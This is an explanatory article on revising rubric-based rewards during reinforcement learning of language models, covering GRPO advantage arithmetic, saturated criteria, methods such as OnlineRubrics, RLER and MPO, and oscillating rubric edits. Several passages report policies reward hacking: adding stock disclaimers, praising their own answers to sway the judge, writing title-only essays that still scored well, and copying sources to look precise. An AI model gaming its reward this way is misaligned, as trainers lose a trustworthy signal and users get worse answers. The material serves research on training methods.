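# Revising rubric rewards during reinforcement learning of language models, and the risk of oscillating edits

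## Rubrics as rewards, and why a fixed rubric stops working

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. Medical explanations, film scripts and research reports have no comparable automatic check. For these tasks, rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a second language model, the judge, to check each answer against a written list of requirements, the rubric.

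Early systems used a fixed rubric throughout training. Since 2025, many methods have rewritten or reweighted the rubric during training, using evidence from the policy's recent outputs, because a rubric that separates good answers from bad ones at the start may stop doing so later. However, an edit that fixes the latest failure can undo an earlier fix, and the policy's behaviour may then oscillate with the rubric. The reasons to revise despite this risk come mostly from the arithmetic that turns a rubric into a training signal.

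### From a list of criteria to a reward

The term "rubric" comes from education, where it means a scoring guide for teachers. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a set of items, or criteria, each with a plain-language description and a weight. A judge applies the standard that the rubric sets, but can also give an overall mark without a rubric.

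A sample from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, shows how specific the criteria can be. The prompt describes a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria, among them these three:

- the response recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5);
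- it shows the calculation step by step (weight 3);
- it mentions that the patient's base deficit, a measure of the acid excess, indicates severe acidosis (weight 2).

The judge gives each criterion $k$ a score $s_k$, here 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. With $w_k$ for the weights, the reward is the weighted average

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Scoring a mathematics answer as right or wrong is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1.

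### From rewards to advantages

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and these responses form a rollout group. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For a group of $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

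$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. In the simplified form that *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives, the update then increases

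$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y_i$ to prompt $x$. (The full version also limits how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability, and penalises distance from a reference model.) A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group matter: four responses that all score 0.9 teach exactly as much as four that all score 0.1, which is nothing.

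### A worked example

Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question four times and the judge applies just the three criteria above. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Response | Dose (5) | Calculation (3) | Base deficit (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.78 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.18 |

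The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root would give advantages of ±1.02 and ±0.68. The dose determines the sign of every advantage, so the policy mostly learns to recommend the right dose.

Once the policy has learned to recommend the right dose in all four responses, and nothing else has changed, the rewards become 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.05. The advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Deleting the dose criterion changes the rewards to 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, but leaves the advantages the same.

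In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a criterion saturated when every response in the group gets full credit for it. Such a criterion adds the same constant, here 5/10, to every reward and to the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it, whatever its weight. A saturated criterion of weight 5 therefore has less influence on the update than an unsaturated one of weight 2.

Dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward gap of 0.1 into an advantage gap of 2, almost as wide as the gap between best and worst in the first table. Two minor criteria therefore now drive updates nearly as large as those that taught the dose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO towards prompts whose responses vary little. One proposal drops the division, but this gives less weight to prompts that the policy rarely gets right.

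For the current update, deleting a saturated criterion has the same effect as keeping it, but the choice can matter at later steps. If the policy starts to leave out the dose in some responses, the criterion will separate them from the others again, at full weight, only if it is still in the rubric.

If the two remaining criteria saturate too, all four rewards equal 1, so the standard deviation and every advantage are zero. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the established term "advantage collapse" for this in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. Every response in the group gets the same reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to learning. Collapse can also happen without saturation. If two responses give only the correct dose (5 points of 10) and the other two give only the calculation and the base deficit (3 + 2 points), all four score 0.5 and the policy learns nothing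 from the differences between them.

### One rubric or many, one judgement or several

A global rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. It is easy to write and inspect, and one edit changes the reward for every prompt. A per-instance rubric, like the bicarbonate example, is written for a single prompt. It can name the specific facts that a good answer needs, but each edit affects only that prompt.

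The judge can also apply the rubric in different ways. With explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion in isolation and a formula combines the scores. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a middle course, in which a single call to the judge returns a separate score for each criterion. The choice limits what evidence a later revision can use. Separate scores show which criterion has saturated, while an overall score shows only that the responses have tied. With an overall score, the cancellation in the example is also no longer guaranteed, because nobody knows how the judge weighed the criteria.

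### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared several of these options, keeping the rubrics fixed throughout training. They assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. For each prompt, a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read a reference answer and wrote a rubric averaging 7.5 criteria, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 sampled responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

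In the main baseline, Direct-Likert, the same judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric variant used a separate rubric for each prompt and had the judge give one overall score based on all the criteria. It beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its gains over Reference-Likert, a baseline whose judge also saw the reference answer, were small.

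To help locate the source of the benefit, the team ran a further experiment, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. Policies scored 23.9% when trained with direct marking, 31.7% with a reference answer, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric written from one. The rubric and the reference answer each added about eight points alone, and using both added about four more. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored the HealthBench policies in both training and testing, so some of the gain there could be skill at satisfying that particular judge. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

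A fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts, such as "response is concise", underperformed the per-instance rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues concluded that effective training needs rubrics written for each prompt. Tian and colleagues later trained a model to write video scripts and found that a fixed shared rubric beat fixed per-prompt rubrics by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over four training runs. The two results are compatible if what matters is how closely the criteria fit the task. The shared rubrics for scripts were still quite specific, because each type of video had its own six-criterion summary of the per-prompt rubrics.

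Weights mattered less than one might expect. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed but suggested, as future work, changing the weights during training to emphasize correctness first and style later. Later methods change the weights and make other revisions, including rewriting the criteria.

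### Why revise during training

This problem predates rubrics. *DeepSeekMath* observed that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tried retraining it on the policy's newer outputs. Rubrics need revision because of three separate problems.

**Criteria saturate.** As the policy improves, more of the original criteria reach full credit across the whole group. In Tian and colleagues' script-writing runs, the cumulative share of these criteria rose throughout, and more steeply towards the end. Chen and colleagues measured the end state, advantage collapse, in a model that alternated between answering prompts and learning to write rubrics, in phases of fixed length. On 100 test prompts, 27% to 32% of groups had collapsed at each checkpoint up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The late rise is suggestive but weak evidence, since it comes from about fifteen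 more groups at a single checkpoint. The rubrics were also changing during the run, so the results show that revision does not automatically fix collapse, but not how a fixed rubric would have performed.

In runs of their own method, Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups and found that 24.5% had collapsed. In 95.5% of the collapsed groups, every response scored at least 0.8, and they conclude that collapse comes almost entirely from criteria that every response already meets. The evidence for this is a little weaker because every response also scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, collapsed or not. Scores can also be equal because the policy writes nearly the same answer eight times, in which case no rubric will separate the answers and rewriting the criteria won't help.

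**Criteria can be too hard at the start.** A criterion that no response meets adds zero to every reward, so it cancels just as a saturated one does. The policy gets no signal from it until a response in a group happens to meet it. This problem seems rarer than saturation, at least at the level of whole groups. Every response scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2% of the collapsed groups that Chen and colleagues examined. That figure doesn't include cases where no response meets one criterion but scores on the others still vary. The right fix is also less obvious than for saturation, because a criterion that every response fails may describe exactly what the policy should learn. Tian and colleagues leave such criteria alone when they revise the rubric of a single prompt, but when they revise a shared rubric, they restate overly difficult criteria as more basic steps that a judge can observe.

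Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge may credit a response for meeting a criterion that stronger judges say it fails, or the rubric may omit an important fault, so that even an accurate judge prefers the worse response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example in which a criterion asks for advice to consult a healthcare provider, and a policy can satisfy it by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer. A better rubric can fix this kind of problem, but an unreliable judge may need to be replaced.

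Writing the rubric more carefully in advance has limited benefit. Gunjal and colleagues included Pitfall criteria for likely errors, and removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest this is because writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating the model's most common or serious mistakes, which is hard to do before training has produced any. Shortcuts are also hard to detect with the statistics that reveal saturation. When only some responses in a group use a shortcut, the rewards differ widely and the advantages look normal, so finding the problem requires reading the responses or scoring them by another standard.

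## What prompts a revision and what it changes

We can describe any method for revising a rubric during training by what evidence prompts a revision and what the revision changes. The evidence has to be recent. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems that change during training, points out that a scoring method can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail to separate the answers that the policy now gives to the same prompt.

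A rubric updater, usually another language model, proposes the edits to a rubric. Instance-level methods use the responses to one prompt to revise the rubric for that prompt, while batch-level methods use responses to many prompts to revise a rubric that those prompts share.

### Six kinds of edit

An edit can create a criterion, update its wording, delete it, reweight it, merge it with another or split it in two. Suppose the task is to write a short article arguing that a city library should stay open until ten at night, and the rubric has four criteria:

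- the article takes a clear position (weight 4);
- it uses a figure and explains what the figure shows (weight 3);
- it answers the main objection (weight 2);
- it reads smoothly (weight 1).

The policy writes three articles, A, B and C, which all take a clear position. A also includes an explained figure, B answers the objection and C reads smoothly, so their rewards are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows each edit applied separately to this original rubric, with the judge scoring every criterion 0 or 1.

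| Edit | A | B | C | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Create "invents no facts" (weight 2); A invented its figure | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 | B, then A and C tied |
| Update: the figure must have a named source; A names none | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B, C, A |
| Delete the position criterion | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | A, B, C |
| Reweight the objection from 2 to 4 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.42 | B, A, C |
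| Merge figure and objection into one criterion (weight 5) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C, then A and B tied |
| Split the figure criterion into using one (2) and explaining it (1); B uses one without explaining it | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | B, A, C |

Only deleting the position criterion keeps the order, because all three articles meet it. Each new reward equals $(10r - 4)/6$, where $r$ is the old reward. Any change of the form $ar + b$, with $a$ positive and both constants the same for the whole group, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, here at +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding a criterion that all three articles meet would also be a change of this form, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number wouldn't change the rewards. Deleting the figure criterion instead would put B first and A last.

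An edit can also change what the policy learns without changing the order of the articles. Raising the objection's weight from 2 to 2.5 leaves A ahead of B and B ahead of C, but the advantages become +0.98, +0.39 and −1.37. The update now makes article B more likely, whereas before it was neutral.

The effect of merging or splitting criteria depends on how the judge gives partial credit. The merged criterion in the table gives nothing for meeting half of the requirement, so A and B both lose credit. If the judge could award 0.5, A and B would both score 0.65, ahead of C.

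### Evidence from one prompt

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a human-written rubric for each prompt and create extra criteria during training. Their method is called OnlineRubrics. For one prompt, an update runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step.
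2. The rubric updater, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, one from each policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive whole-number weights. If it finds nothing worth adding, it returns an empty list.
3. A further call removes duplicates, which would otherwise count the same quality twice. About eight new criteria remain.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

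In the algorithm that Rezaei and colleagues published, the list of new criteria starts empty at each step, so each new criterion applies only to the update it was written for, although they write that elicitation expands and strengthens rubrics over time.

One example from Rezaei and colleagues is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The only criterion, with a weight of 9, is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses mention it and tie. The first adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers count as a strength, and the second adds an accurate but unneeded remark about solubility. A new criterion for the first remark, weighted 3 for example, would break the tie by changing the rewards to 1 and 0.75. But the first remark is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The updater is instructed to base each criterion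 on one of the responses and not on its own knowledge alone, so a confident error could earn reward.

The formal argument for adding criteria assumes a true reward, a weighted sum of everything that matters in a response. The rubric contains some of these criteria and misses others. Let $g_U$ be the policy gradient (the direction of the weight update) under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric. Then

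$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the missing criteria's weights. Moving a missing criterion into the rubric lowers this upper limit on the error. The argument only works if the updater finds criteria that belong to the true reward and gives them the right weights. A spurious criterion, like one about limewater's specificity, adds an error that the formula leaves out.

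Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts, whose human-written rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria, and 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics, whose human-written rubrics averaged 18.0. They scored the results on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics and on public benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses with a baseline's. All figures in the table are percentages.

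| Rubric in training | General prompts | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, length-controlled | Expert prompts | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs, initial model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| With criteria from pairs, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

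The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for length, so longer responses probably explain much of it. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about four of its 198 questions. The roughly two-point gains on held-out prompts are modest but appear in both domains.

Pairs clearly beat single responses on the public benchmarks, but only barely on the held-out general prompts. The single-response baseline also drew its responses from the reference model, so its updater had neither a comparison nor responses from the current policy. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two disadvantages.

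Using the previous step's policy as the control worked about as well as using the initial model, plausibly because consecutive versions of the policy write similar responses. A feature that differs between them is therefore more likely to vary among the current policy's eight responses too. If all eight share a feature that the initial model's responses lack, a criterion for that feature saturates immediately.

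The quality of the new criteria also depends on whether the judge can apply them. Rezaei and colleagues compared judges with human graders on the human-written criteria and found an average AUC of 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the new criteria, such as a requirement to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", are vaguer than the human-written ones, and judges may well apply them less reliably.

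In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) let new criteria persist. They use Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER) to train a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Before training, they retrieve documents for most prompts, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from those documents. For about 4,000 prompts borrowed from Gunjal and colleagues, they use the rubrics that came with the prompts. The initial criteria stay in the rubric for the whole run.

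At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses in a rollout group, the search results behind them and the existing rubric. It then writes positive criteria that reward strengths or newly found facts the rubric doesn't yet mention, and negative criteria that penalize faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise. Both kinds go into a second list, the active criteria, which is kept alongside the permanent ones.

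RLER keeps the active list short by using the judge's scores, which are 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion and response. It deletes every active criterion on which the whole group scored the same, ranks the others by standard deviation and keeps a fixed number from the top. When a share $p$ of the group meets a criterion and the rest fail it outright, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This peaks at 0.5 when the group divides evenly and falls to 0.33 when one response in eight differs from the rest. Because the ranking ignores the criteria's weights, a trivial criterion that divides the group evenly can-displace one that catches a serious fault in a single response. The deletion rule also removes criteria that are still too hard for the policy, as well as saturated ones.

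Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 16,000 example runs and then trained it with RLER. The reinforcement learning raised the average over four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Revising the rubric probably accounts for only a minor part of that gain. In a comparison over about 2,500 steps, keeping only the initial criteria lowered the average of three benchmarks by up to 2 points, though the gap widened as training went on.

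The source of the initial criteria mattered about as much. In 500-step runs with fixed rubrics, the average score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with a general prompt for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria written without searching, and to 56.7 with search-based criteria.

Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. Reinforcement learning evidently still works with a weak updater and judge, but without a matching run on a fixed rubric, it isn't clear whether the updater's edits helped.

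Updating the rubrics made little difference in a baseline from *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main method trains the policy to write rubrics itself, but the baseline used a separate, untrained updater of the same size as the policy. Averaged over five benchmarks and three training runs, an 8B policy scored 53.19 with changing rubrics and 52.90 with fixed ones, while a 14B policy scored 59.07 and 59.05. The updater was weaker than GPT-4.1, so this result doesn't contradict the gain in *DR Tulu*, but it does suggest that the gain depends on which model writes the edits.

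### Evidence from many prompts

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which revises a rubric that many prompts share. MPO uses PPO rather than the newer GRPO. In the essay-writing experiments, the updater revises a single rubric after every ten batches of 64 essays. It receives the task description, the current rubric and a random sample of cases from those batches. Each case contains the prompt, the policy's response, the judge's score and, where one exists, a reference solution.

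A revision then has three stages: analysis, refinement and merging. The updater first checks whether each score was deserved and what the rubric overlooked. Next, it writes a full revised rubric for each case. Finally, it combines these rubrics into one, under a word limit, and the judge applies the merged rubric to the following batches.

Kim and colleagues report a case in which the prompt asked for an essay arguing that the US drug enforcement agency does more harm than good. The policy replied that it was ready and asked for the instruction, and the judge gave this reply 3 points out of 5. According to the analysis, the response deserved no points for following the task. The refined rubric explicitly required essay length and widened the scale to 10 points, with 0 for an essay that ignores the claim.

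A single MPO revision can create, update, reweight and split criteria at once. The essay rubric began as an instruction to score the essay's "discourse" from 0 to 5. A final version has nine categories worth 125 points in total, from content and argumentation (30) to persuasiveness (10).

Kim and colleagues describe this growth mathematically as repeated splitting. A coarse rubric puts many different responses in one category and gives them all the category's average reward. Each revision is supposed to divide the existing categories into smaller ones, so that the reward follows real quality more closely. The procedure doesn't enforce these splits, and because the merging prompt calls for a concise combination of several rewrites, the result can easily lose a distinction that the previous rubric made.

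The growing number of points also matters. Going from 5 points to 125 would change nothing by itself in GRPO, but Kim and colleagues deliberately trained on the raw score to amplify small distinctions. A larger score also reduces the relative effect of PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Their comparisons with fixed rubrics therefore mix the effect of better criteria with the effect of a larger reward.

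The policy in these experiments was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and the judges were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the finished essays in pairs, and the table gives the resulting Elo ratings, where higher means more wins. GPT-4o had also improved the AutoPrompt rubric before training began.

| Judge | MPO | Initial rubric, fixed | Expert rubric, fixed | AutoPrompt rubric, fixed |
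|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 970 |
| 72B | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 |

By the Elo formula, the 133-point lead over the initial rubric with the 72B judge corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The policy rated 706 had collapsed into writing only a title, which the judge often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed also failed. Title-only essays appeared during MPO runs too, but revisions to the rubric corrected the problem. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence for revising during training, because the expert rubric was far more detailed than the one MPO started from.

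MPO also beat a rubric that a researcher had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. The margin was 61 rating points with the 72B judge and 145 with the 32B judge. None of these baselines trained a fresh policy on only MPO's final rubric. Such a run would show whether the policy benefits from revising the rubric during training or just from the quality of the final rubric.

The results on other tasks were more mixed:

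- In ethical reasoning, MPO's verdicts matched the human ones in 68.6% of cases, against 63.8% with the fixed initial rubric.
- In mathematics the gain was smaller, 50.4% against 48.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that shared guidelines help less when everything depends on the steps of one particular problem, even though they kept separate rubrics for 21 groups of problems.
- In summarizing legislation, MPO came closest to human summaries by word overlap but lost to the AutoPrompt rubric in GPT-4o's comparisons, 1079 to 1149. GPT-4o may have favored the policy trained on a rubric that it had helped write.

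### What each kind of evidence can miss

The gains from OnlineRubrics, RLER and MPO don't show which kind of evidence is better, because their tasks, models and algorithms all differ, though Tian and colleagues later re-ran MPO and RLER on the same task. The two kinds of evidence miss different problems.

The group of responses sampled for one prompt is small. If a fault occurs in 5% of the policy's responses to a prompt, a group of eight contains no example of it about two times in three. OnlineRubrics goes through its training prompts three times, so it has only three chances per prompt to detect the fault. An oddity in a single response can also lead to a new criterion.

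An instance-level updater also can't detect whether a fault is common across prompts. Rezaei and colleagues mention policies that learn to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", because this sways the judge. The habit depends little on the question, but an instance-level updater has to detect it separately for each prompt.

Batch-level evidence can expose such a habit after a few cases, and one edit then corrects the reward for every prompt. Such evidence is less suited to rare failures. If MPO's updater read 20 of the 640 essays written between two revisions, a fault in 1% of them would appear in the sample only about 18% of the time. Even then, the merging stage might drop the resulting refinement, because it has to fit the refinements from all the cases into a limited number of words. The policy also keeps earning reward for a shortcut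 until the next revision, up to ten batches later.

Merging sometimes fails in the opposite way and leaves details of one prompt in the rubric used for all of them. The final essay rubric that Kim and colleagues print gives 0 points for content with significant factual errors, and its example is an essay that calls CEMEX, a cement company, a major sugar producer. This detail is harmless as an illustration, but the final rubric for summarizing bills has a worse one. Its description of a fully faithful summary mentions a ban on certifying election results before provisional ballots are counted. Few bills contain such a ban, and a judge that reads the description literally could mark down an accurate summary of a farm bill.

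Neither kind of evidence includes the rubric's history. OnlineRubrics discards its new criteria after every update. RLER gives its updater the current criteria but not the deleted ones. Once no response copies its sources, RLER drops the criterion against copying, and the updater has no record of it. MPO's updater receives the current rubric without the failures that shaped it. If every essay in its sample is of normal length, a length requirement seems unnecessary, and nothing in the evidence links it to the earlier failure, in which the policy asked for an instruction it already had.

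## What oscillation is and how chasing recent failures produces it

Once the updater has deleted the length requirement, the policy may return to one-line replies, and the next revision will probably restore the requirement. If this keeps happening, the rubric is oscillating, meaning that later edits repeatedly reverse earlier ones and the policy's behaviour swings with them. The definition includes both parts because either can occur alone. Criteria can be added and removed without changing what the policy writes, and behaviour can swing under a fixed rubric for other reasons, such as a learning rate that is too high.

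The word also has a looser use. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a rubric generator and a judge, and write that the gradient direction can "oscillate" when different rubrics lead to different expected rewards. Their formula for the variance of the generator's gradient estimate has two parts:

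$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}_r\left(p(r)\,u(r)\right).$$

Here $p(r)$ is the chance that the judge picks the preferred response when it uses rubric $r$, and $u(r)$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the generator writes $r$. The second part is large when the signal varies a lot between the rubrics that the generator might write at one moment. The order of those rubrics doesn't affect it, so the formula doesn't measure oscillation, in which later edits undo earlier ones. Xu and colleagues use the formula to justify training the judge and the generator in turn.

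### One edit history, four explanations

Suppose a policy answers science questions, and its updater adds a criterion for brevity, later removes it, and then adds it again. At least four different processes could produce this history.

| Process | Why the criterion comes and goes | What happens to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Answers are too long, then too terse, then too long again | Length swings after each edit |
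| Curriculum | The policy learns brevity, then full coverage, then both at once | Answers cover more at the second addition than at the first |
| Drift | The first version forbids repetition, but the one that returns demands a single sentence | Answers keep getting shorter, past what anyone wanted |
| Random flicker | The updater happens to read different samples | Length hardly changes |

The log of edits is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone has to collect responses to the same prompts at each stage and compare their length and completeness by a fixed standard.

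Some edit histories are still borderline. If the updater removes the brevity criterion because every answer meets it, and answers slowly get longer, restoring it is a sensible repair. This becomes oscillation when the updater removes and restores the criterion many times, even if no single edit looks like a mistake.

One-directional change is easier to recognise, though it is not always clear whether to call it a curriculum or drift. Tian and colleagues replace criteria that have saturated, so the standard rises and an old criterion needs to return only if the policy relapses. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains a policy together with a rubric generator, shows how the rubric for a fixed question changes during training. For a question about emotional support, four generic criteria became three denser ones, and "offers coping strategies" turned into a checklist with examples. For a mathematics problem,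 the main criterion, with a weight of 0.80, came to include the expected answer. This is drift only if the generator got that answer wrong, because the rubric then rewards matching a mistake instead of solving the problem.

Some flicker is unavoidable with any updater, because a language model can write different rubrics from the same evidence. *RubricRM* (2026), a study of reward models for images, sampled five rubrics for each instruction with nothing else changed. The criteria and their weights were largely consistent across samples, but not identical.

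Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a real edit history similar to the brevity case in *HarnessRL*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a system that revises each prompt's rubric, and they traced the edits for one randomly chosen prompt about which properties make cellulose filter paper suitable for analytical and clinical use. At step 30 the updater replaced an original criterion with several new ones, including some on coupling chemistry, the reactions that bind other molecules to the paper. At step 130 it deleted the criterion on naming the reaction. At step 260 it restored both criteria on coupling chemistry, and at step 280 it lowered their weights to 1.

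The rubric clearly reversed an earlier edit, but the evidence that the policy's behavior also reversed is weak. A stronger model compared the policy's responses with a fixed set of eight others without seeing any rubric. The policy's score rose from 58.1 at step 130 to 61.0 at step 260, so its responses were not getting worse overall between the deletion and the restoration. A swing in one narrow habit, such as naming the reaction, might still not show up in a general quality score.

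The group's average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 over the same 130 steps, during a period of modest improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the changed rubric, so the reward curve alone would have been a misleading measure of progress.

### How an edit reaches the policy

A rubric edit affects the policy only through the advantages, so its effect on behaviour shows up in later responses. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the size of that effect is hard to predict from the size of the edit.

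Suppose a rollout group has two responses, one complete but long and the other concise but incomplete. The rubric has one criterion for completeness and one for brevity.

| Weights (completeness, brevity) | Reward, complete but long | Reward, concise but incomplete | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | +1 and −1 |
| 1.01 and 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.495 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.495 | 0.505 | −1 and +1 |

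The weights in the second row almost remove the first row's preference for completeness, but the policy learns exactly the same thing from both. Changing each weight by 0.02 from the second row to the third makes the policy learn the opposite just as strongly.

The same holds for larger groups, as long as they contain only these two kinds of response. If a share $p$ of the group is complete but long, and the rubric favours that kind, its advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the other kind's is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Now treat the policy as a single choice between the two kinds, with one parameter for the log-odds of choosing the long one. The average push on that parameter is

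$$p(1-p)\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)p\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The push is 0.5 when half the group's responses are long and 0.3 when nine in ten are. The weights determine only whether the push is positive or negative, not its size.

Other differences within the group reduce the effect. Suppose the rubric also has a correctness criterion with a weight of 2, and the group has four responses, one correct and one incorrect of each kind. Swapping 1.01 and 0.99 now moves each advantage by only 0.02, so the correct, complete response goes from +1.01 to +0.99. But once the policy gets the facts right every time, correctness saturates and no longer affects the advantages, and the same swap again reverses every advantage. A policy may therefore become more sensitive to small edits late in training, when the criteria that used to dominate have saturated.

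When the weights are this close, the judge's inconsistency also matters. Wang and colleagues had their judge grade the same groups of responses repeatedly, and the 95th percentile of the variation in a group's average reward was 3.1 points out of 100. The gap between 0.505 and 0.495 is one point on that scale, and scores for single responses presumably vary more than an average over eight.

### Noise: editing whichever criterion looks worst

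The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) uses the term "short-term" evolution for methods that regenerate criteria from the policy's current behaviour and discard earlier diagnoses. A simple rule of this kind would strengthen whichever criterion failed most often in the latest batch. But a batch gives only a rough estimate of how often a criterion fails.

If a criterion truly fails 30% of the time and the updater reads one response to each of 64 prompts, the standard error of the measured failure rate is

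$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{64}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. With 20 responses it is 10.2 points. A reading of 36% one time and 25% the next is nothing unusual, even if the policy hasn't changed at all.

Suppose one criterion truly fails 30% of the time and another 25%, and that they fail independently. In a batch of 64 prompts, the second will look worse than the first about one time in four. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take around 430 prompts. If five criteria all truly fail 30% of the time, chance alone decides which looks worst, and it will be a different one in the next batch four times out of five.

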